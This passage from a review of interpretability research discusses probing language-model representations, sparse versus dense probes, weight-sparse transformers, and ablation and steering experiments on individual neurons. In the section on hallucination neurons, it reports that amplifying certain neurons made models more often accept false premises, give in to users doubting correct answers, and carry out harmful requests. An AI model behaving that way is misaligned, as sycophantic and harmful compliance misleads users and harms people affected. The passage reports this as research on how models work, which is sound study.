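A researcher can model the probe on the component that reads the representation, rather than borrow limits from biology. In 2020, Pimentel and Valvoda recommended using the strongest probe available to estimate how much information is present. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues considered how much information a given component could extract, and concluded that the probe should then have the same architecture as that component. The usual linear probe is a special case because it matches a model's final layer, which is a linear map followed by a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities).

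They tested the idea on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head compares the vectors rᵢ and rⱼ of two words by computing

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)·(Q rⱼ)

where K and Q are learned matrices, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights. The probe has the same form and size, but its K and Q start at random values and learn to predict a sentence's syntax tree, the diagram of which word depends on which. The probability it assigns to a tree is the product of the attention weights along the tree's edges, divided by the sum of that product over all possible trees.

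An English sentence carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from its variants ALBERT and RoBERTa, in each case from a middle or later layer. It extracted far less from an untrained network of the same design. When Pimentel and colleagues forced K and Q to be equal, as a popular earlier kind of probe in effect did, the best result in English fell to 23 bits. Real heads don't have this restriction, so the simpler probe understated what they could extract.

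They then put BERT's own attention weights into the same formula, and none of its heads produced anything close to a syntax tree. Several heads might each use part of the syntactic information, or BERT might not use it at all. The probe's score is only an upper limit on what a head uses, and nobody knows how far actual use falls below it.

To apply the principle, the researcher must also choose which component the probe should match. For a single later MLP neuron, the matching probe is a dense linear one with a threshold, applied to the normalised residual stream. For all the remaining layers together, it is a probe as powerful as the rest of the model, and the objections to unlimited probes apply again. In 2021, Ivanova and colleagues asked researchers who study usability to state their reasons for each constraint. Naming the component that reads the representation is one way to do so, but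 it doesn't justify a limit of ten inputs when that component is an MLP neuron in a dense transformer.

### Storing features and reading them back

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies how many features a layer can hold if later neurons must read them linearly. It separates two properties that researchers often treat as one. Features have a linear representation if the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Az, where z lists the strengths of m features. They are linearly accessible if some matrix B recovers every strength to within a small error, so that Bᵀx ≈ z.

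The first does not guarantee the second. If at most n features are active at once, classical results show that about n log(m/n) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear search to recover them exactly. For linear readout, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to n² log m is enough, and that at least about

(n² / log n) · log(m/n)

are necessary, up to a constant. Linear reading therefore costs far more room when many features are active together, though the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

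These guarantees cover every possible combination of active features, including the one in which all the interference pushes the same way. With a million features, the construction in 4,096 dimensions guarantees correct halfway thresholds for only about four features at a time, and a guarantee for 100 would require about 2.2 million dimensions. In the random example above, by contrast, 100 features at once caused errors of only 0.07 per cent in 4,096 dimensions. Training doesn't have to protect a language model against combinations that never occur in text, so the average case is probably closer to the input a later neuron receives. However, features in real text do not occur independently.

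The proofs also support the linear probe as a model of a single neuron. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, does not reduce the number of dimensions needed by more than a constant factor. If such a neuron's output is always higher when a feature is present than when it is absent, its weighted sum must already separate the two cases. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer reader could gain.

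In the geometry of Garg and colleagues, a limit on the size of a transformer's weights rules out weights that separate features by cancelling large overlaps. The weights that read a feature need not point in the feature's direction. They only have to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the *other* features. For example, suppose two features have the heavily overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The weights (1, −4/3) give exactly 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, but their length is 1.67, so they amplify any unrelated noise by that factor. If the overlap were 0.99, perfect separation would take weights of length 7.1. Conversely, Garg and colleagues prove that if all directions and weights have length 1 and the permitted error shrinks to nothing, each feature's weights must align with its own direction, and different features must be perpendicular.

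Even if every feature is linearly accessible, the next layer can't read each one separately, because a layer of 16,384 neurons computes only 16,384 weighted sums. A property may be usable in the sense that some neuron could read it, even though all the neurons are already used for other things.

Some features are not single directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from the weak one, that some are, and lists counterexamples to the strong one. One counterexample is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A single neuron can pick out Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest, but it can't pick out "Tuesday or Friday", because no straight line separates those two points from the other five.

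Sometimes a linear probe fails because the researcher chose the wrong label. Gurnee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers could at first find the state of the board only with nonlinear probes. Later work found that the network represented each square linearly, as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether a piece is black depends on both which player it belongs to and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum of those two facts can't determine the color.

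### Transformers with few-input readers

Researchers can build a reader that uses only a few inputs by training a model with most of its weights at zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

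Such a neuron reads from a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream and writes to a few. Suppose the stream has 2,000 channels and each neuron reads two and writes to two. If training placed these connections at random, a later neuron would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of reading a channel that a given earlier neuron writes to. It would then have nonzero effective weights on only about 16 of 8,000 earlier neurons, and a k-sparse probe would be a fair model of it.

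Gao and colleagues tested these models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when everything else was fixed at its average activation. When a sparse and a dense model performed equally well in training, these parts had about one sixteenth as many connections in the sparse model.

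The part of the model that closes strings has 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. Together, the two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher could list nearly everything that reads them. A researcher can't find readers this way in a dense layer, where every later neuron has some weight on every earlier one.

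A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined the connections in weight-sparse transformers one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in the dense Pythia-70M.

At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights are worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense models.

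They have also begun to use sparse models to explain dense ones, though the results are preliminary. They train a sparse model beside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. Each bridge's encoder applies a linear map that can weight every coordinate of the dense model's stream, then keeps only the strongest outputs. A neuron that reads two channels of the sparse model may therefore correspond to one that reads thousands of coordinates in the dense model.

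## Whether the selected neurons affect the model's output

The connections in a dense transformer don't show which neurons the output depends on, so researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. They can test the case for sparse probes this way. If it is right, properties that a probe can read from a few neurons should affect the output more than properties that only a dense probe can read.

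### What a fair comparison would involve

To test this prediction, researchers would need a large set of properties. For each one, they would fit a k-sparse probe and a dense linear probe to the same layer and text, and record both accuracies on held-out examples. They would then change the activations along each probe's weights and measure the part of the output that the property should control. If the property is whether a subject is singular or plural, they could measure the difference between the model's scores for "is" and "are". Finally, they could check whether sparse or dense accuracy better predicts the size of the effect across all the properties.

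The two changes need the same strength. Moving four neurons by 1 each gives a change of length 2, but a change of the same length spread evenly over 16,384 neurons moves each by only 0.016. Later layers receive a layer's activations only through its output matrix W_out, so it is probably best to give both changes the same length in the residual stream, ‖W_out Δa‖, where Δa is the vector of changes.

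Let m be the output measure and gⱼ = ∂m/∂aⱼ its sensitivity to neuron j. For small changes,

change in m ≈ g·Δa

so a change of length δ along the probe's weights w shifts m by about δ(g·w)/‖w‖. The weights w depend on how the activations vary with the label, and g depends on what later layers do with the activations. Fitting a probe reveals nothing about g.

The earlier neurons A = y + z and B = z + e show how a more accurate probe can have a weaker effect on the output. The best probe on both neurons is close to A − B, and is far more accurate than the best probe on A alone. If later layers use only A, then g is (1, 0), and a change of length δ shifts m by δ along the probe on A but by only 0.71δ along the two-neuron probe. If later layers use A − B, the two-neuron probe has the stronger effect, shifting m by 1.41δ compared with δ for the probe on A.

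The study would also need controls. Changing random neurons in the same layer by the same amount would show how much damage any disturbance does, and testing on text where the property is irrelevant would reveal side effects. With six properties, a rank correlation between accuracy and effect has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, but only about 0.2 with 100.

None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison in full. Some compare dense probes with interventions, and others intervene on a few neurons without testing a dense alternative.

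### Properties that a network stores without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was almost the same as the 82.9 per cent it reached when the training sentences had varied in tense.

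Much of this information came from the initial word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent on the ordinary task. A network can therefore inherit a property and keep it without needing it.

Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues when they argue that sparse probes give more reliable evidence that a network uses a property. But that work used a probe with a hidden layer of 200 units, so its results leave open whether a sparse probe would have failed to detect the unneeded property.

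Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly by removing properties from the last layer of BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it read, and trained another probe on what remained. For a property with two values, each round replaces the activation vector h with

h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

where w holds the current probe's weights. They repeated this until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it did so about 94 per cent of the time, because in this experiment the input included the word itself.

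| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
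| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a decodable property with no measurable use, though this depends on the task. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, but removing them slightly improved word prediction. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because deleting 738 of 768 directions ruins the representation whichever directions they are.

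Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. The rank correlation was only about 0.09 in magnitude, but it comes from six properties and depends heavily on how the probes are scored. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy mainly because 86 per cent of words share one label. If we subtract the share of the most common label from each accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy rises to 0.77. This is still not significant with six properties, and the number of deleted directions also differs between them. The experiment therefore shows that a property can be decodable without being important here, but it gives little evidence about how well dense probe accuracy predicts importance in general, and none about sparse accuracy.

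### Rankings for decoding and rankings for control

Antverg and Belinkov come closest to the fair comparison. After scoring their three rankings of M-BERT's units by probe accuracy, they altered the top-ranked units and looked at which words the model then predicted. They counted a change as successful if the model produced another form of the same word, with a different value of the attribute, such as "slept" for "sleeps". A change to an unrelated word counted only as an error.

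Setting units to zero hardly worked. They could usually zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, with no increase in errors. After 600 to 700 units the model made many errors, but mostly by predicting meaningless punctuation. They had more success with what they call translation, which moves each chosen unit towards its average for the other value of the attribute:

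hⱼ ← hⱼ + αⱼ(qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z))

Here qⱼ(z) is unit j's average over words with the current value z, and qⱼ(z′) is its average over words with the target value z′. The multiplier αⱼ is 8 for the top-ranked unit and falls towards 0 for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating 50 units from the mean-difference ranking changed 37 per cent of words as intended, while zeroing the same 50 changed none.

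For layer 2, the table gives the share of words changed as intended and, in brackets, how many units had been altered when altering more stopped helping.

| Ranking of units | English tense | Spanish number | Spanish gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 38% (30) | 35% (60) | 37% (50) |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 39% (60) | 28% (110) | 29% (50) |
| Greedy choice for the Gaussian classifier | 26% (150) | 19% (100) | 25% (80) |

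Like a sparse probe, the greedy method searches for small sets of units that decode well, and with few units its choices gave the best decoding. In layer 2, however, they gave the weakest control over the model's output. Across all three layers, the linear classifier's ranking changed more words as intended than the greedy ranking did in eight of nine cases. Good decoding from a few units therefore did not mean that M-BERT relied on them more. This compares sparse and dense probes only roughly, because the two rankings also came from different kinds of classifier.

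The interventions were not matched in strength either. For an attribute with two values, the mean-difference ranking selects the units with the largest gaps between class averages. Translation moves each unit in proportion to that gap, with the largest multipliers applied to the largest gaps. This ranking therefore produces the strongest intervention for any number of units, which could explain part of its advantage. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the mean-difference and linear rankings did about equally well.

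### Why ablation can mislead

A model can use units even when ablating them, or setting them to zero, doesn't change its output. Suppose that ten units each output +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, and a later layer treats a word as feminine if their sum is positive. For a feminine word the sum is 10. Ablating four units lowers it to 6, and ablating nine lowers it to 1, so the output stays the same. If a researcher instead translates four units from +1 to −2, the sum becomes 6 − 8 = −2 and the layer treats the word as masculine. Translation changes the output here because it adds evidence against the original answer instead of only removing evidence for it.

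Ablation can also miss a property the model uses if later layers compensate for the missing signal, or if they can compute the answer from other information in the test text. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a neuron.

A large effect can also be misleading. A neuron that helps to represent "social security" also responds to other phrases, so setting it to zero can harm predictions unrelated to social security. Setting a neuron to a value it rarely takes can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Removing a very active neuron also changes the standard deviation that the normalising step divides the residual stream by, which rescales the signals from all the other neurons. Translation has side effects too. In the Spanish example, it caused errors on 49 per cent of words, and about a quarter of those errors were not the intended change.

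### One French neuron and several factual ones

Gurnee and colleagues ablated some of the neurons that their sparse probes had found. When a neuron responded to a language or a type of document, they set it to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent and barely changed the loss on other text. Zero is a reasonable choice for this neuron because the neuron's usual value on other text is close to zero. The result is good evidence that the small model uses the neuron for French.

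In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2 per cent. The effect was 40 times smaller than in the smaller model, and the larger model has about 43 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this result if larger models spread the same job over more neurons. A 1-sparse probe can classify French text well in both models, so we could not tell from its accuracy how much the effect differs.

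Gurnee and colleagues prompted models with a few examples to classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive. Ablating individual neurons that detected these facts had very little effect on the answers. The paper suggests that other neurons may carry the same fact, or that the model may have computed the fact earlier and these neurons merely respond to it.

Ablating more neurons at once could distinguish the explanations. If several neurons share the job, removing them together should do much more damage than the sum of their individual effects. If the neurons only respond to a fact that later layers get from elsewhere, removing all of them should still have little effect, while changing the earlier source should alter both the neurons' activations and the answer. Correlations between the neurons can't distinguish the explanations, because the neurons would correlate under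 either one.

Redundancy seems the more likely reason for the weak French effect, since the small model clearly relied on its French neuron. For gender, an earlier source is at least as plausible as redundancy, because many first names reveal a person's gender. Gurnee and colleagues probed only the surname to reduce the influence of first names, but the model can still use the first name through attention when it answers a question. For occupation and being alive, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

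### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Small groups of neurons can control an output when researchers choose the neurons for their effect on it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of unfinished sentences whose subjects differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Some sentences put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb.

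They scored each neuron by its attribution, an estimate of its effect on that difference:

attribution of neuron j = average of Δaⱼ · ∂m/∂aⱼ

Here Δaⱼ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair, and ∂m/∂aⱼ is the sensitivity of the output to that neuron. The average of Δaⱼ alone is the mean difference. Attribution adds information about later layers, which a probe lacks. For example, a neuron with a difference of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.01 contributes only 0.02, while one with a difference of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.4 contributes 0.2. Ranking by mean difference would place the first neuron higher, even though the second contributes ten times as much.

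To check these estimates, Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. They computed

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the intact model, m_kept from the model with only the chosen neurons active, and m_none from the model with every neuron fixed. If the three values were 4, 3.6 and 0, faithfulness would be 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the chosen neurons and leaving the rest active. If the rest can still produce the right verb, the chosen set is incomplete.

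About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These counts treat the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two neurons. The reverse test checks for redundancy, because spare neurons outside the set would have kept the verb correct. With earlier methods, such a set needed far fewer SAE latents than neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by measuring neurons just after the nonlinearity and by computing the sensitivities through a simplified, linear version of each nonlinear step. They used this version only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

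Even a single neuron can affect the model's output. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the activation of one neuron, which responds to text about state capitals, by factors between 0 and 2. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions.

These experiments show that an output can depend on only a few neurons, which makes the prediction about sparse probes more plausible. But the experiments selected those neurons by attribution, so they can't show that an accurate sparse probe would have found them. This would be easy to test on subject-verb agreement by training sparse and dense probes for grammatical number on the same sentences, then comparing how their neurons and the attributed neurons affect the output.

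### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma 2 models and for steering the models, which means making their output express a chosen concept. Simple representation-based methods such as the difference between class means did best at detection. Prompting did best at steering, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. SAEs were not competitive on either task. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

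The benchmark treats detection and steering as separate skills, which is the right approach for choosing a tool. For the fair comparison, we need to know whether the concepts a method detects best are also the ones it steers best. A ranking of methods can't show this, because one method could rank first at both tasks even if its detection score for a concept didn't predict how well it could steer that concept.

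### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Work on hallucinations (plausible but false answers) does intervene on neurons that sparse probes selected. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to trivia questions from six language models and trained L1 probes to tell false answers from correct ones. They called the neurons with positive weights, less than 0.1 per cent of each model's neurons, H-neurons. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe detected false answers with 83.6 per cent accuracy, against 65.2 per cent for a probe on the same number of random neurons. The probes usually worked on other kinds of question too, but on questions about things that don't exist, the one for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than its random counterpart (43.1 against 50.6 per cent).

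Gao, Chen and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, gave in to a user who doubted a correct answer, or carried out a harmful request. All four generally became more common as the factor increased, though not always steadily. For each increase of 1 in the factor, the rates rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

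This suggests that neurons from a sparse probe can influence behaviour. The probe's labels marked false answers, but the interventions changed a somewhat different behaviour, which was how readily the models complied. Gao, Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, of which hallucination is one result. To show that these neurons have an unusual influence, a study has to change other neurons equally strongly and compare the effects.

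Cavus and colleagues made one such comparison, using random neurons from the same layers. They tested the nine neurons their probe had selected for trivia in Gemma 3 4B and the seven it had selected for biomedical questions in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. Each condition used 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Condition | Gemma, trivia: correct answers (%) | MedGemma, biomedical: correct answers (%) |
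|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues interpret the drops in accuracy after suppression as confirmation that the selected neurons have a causal effect. The drops were statistically significant, but the test compared suppressing these neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with suppressing random neurons. In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than suppressing random ones did, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the drop from suppressing the selected ones, so an arbitrary disturbance can change accuracy at least as much as suppressing the selected neurons does.

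The direction of the effects is also puzzling. Accuracy fell in both models, whether Cavus and colleagues suppressed the neurons or doubled their activity. We would expect this from general damage, but if the neurons promoted hallucination, suppressing them should have made answers more accurate. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including neurons whose activity predicts correct answers. They also measured factual accuracy and not compliance, so their results don't directly contradict those of Gao, Chen and colleagues.

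Cavus and colleagues leave a stricter control to future work, intervening on neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If those neurons had the same effect, the sparse probe would have found neurons that affect the output, but not the only ones that do. Their dense probe ranked mostly different neurons highest than the sparse probe did. Suppressing the same number of top neurons from each ranking, with changes of the same length in the residual stream, would show which kind of probe had found the more influential neurons for this property.
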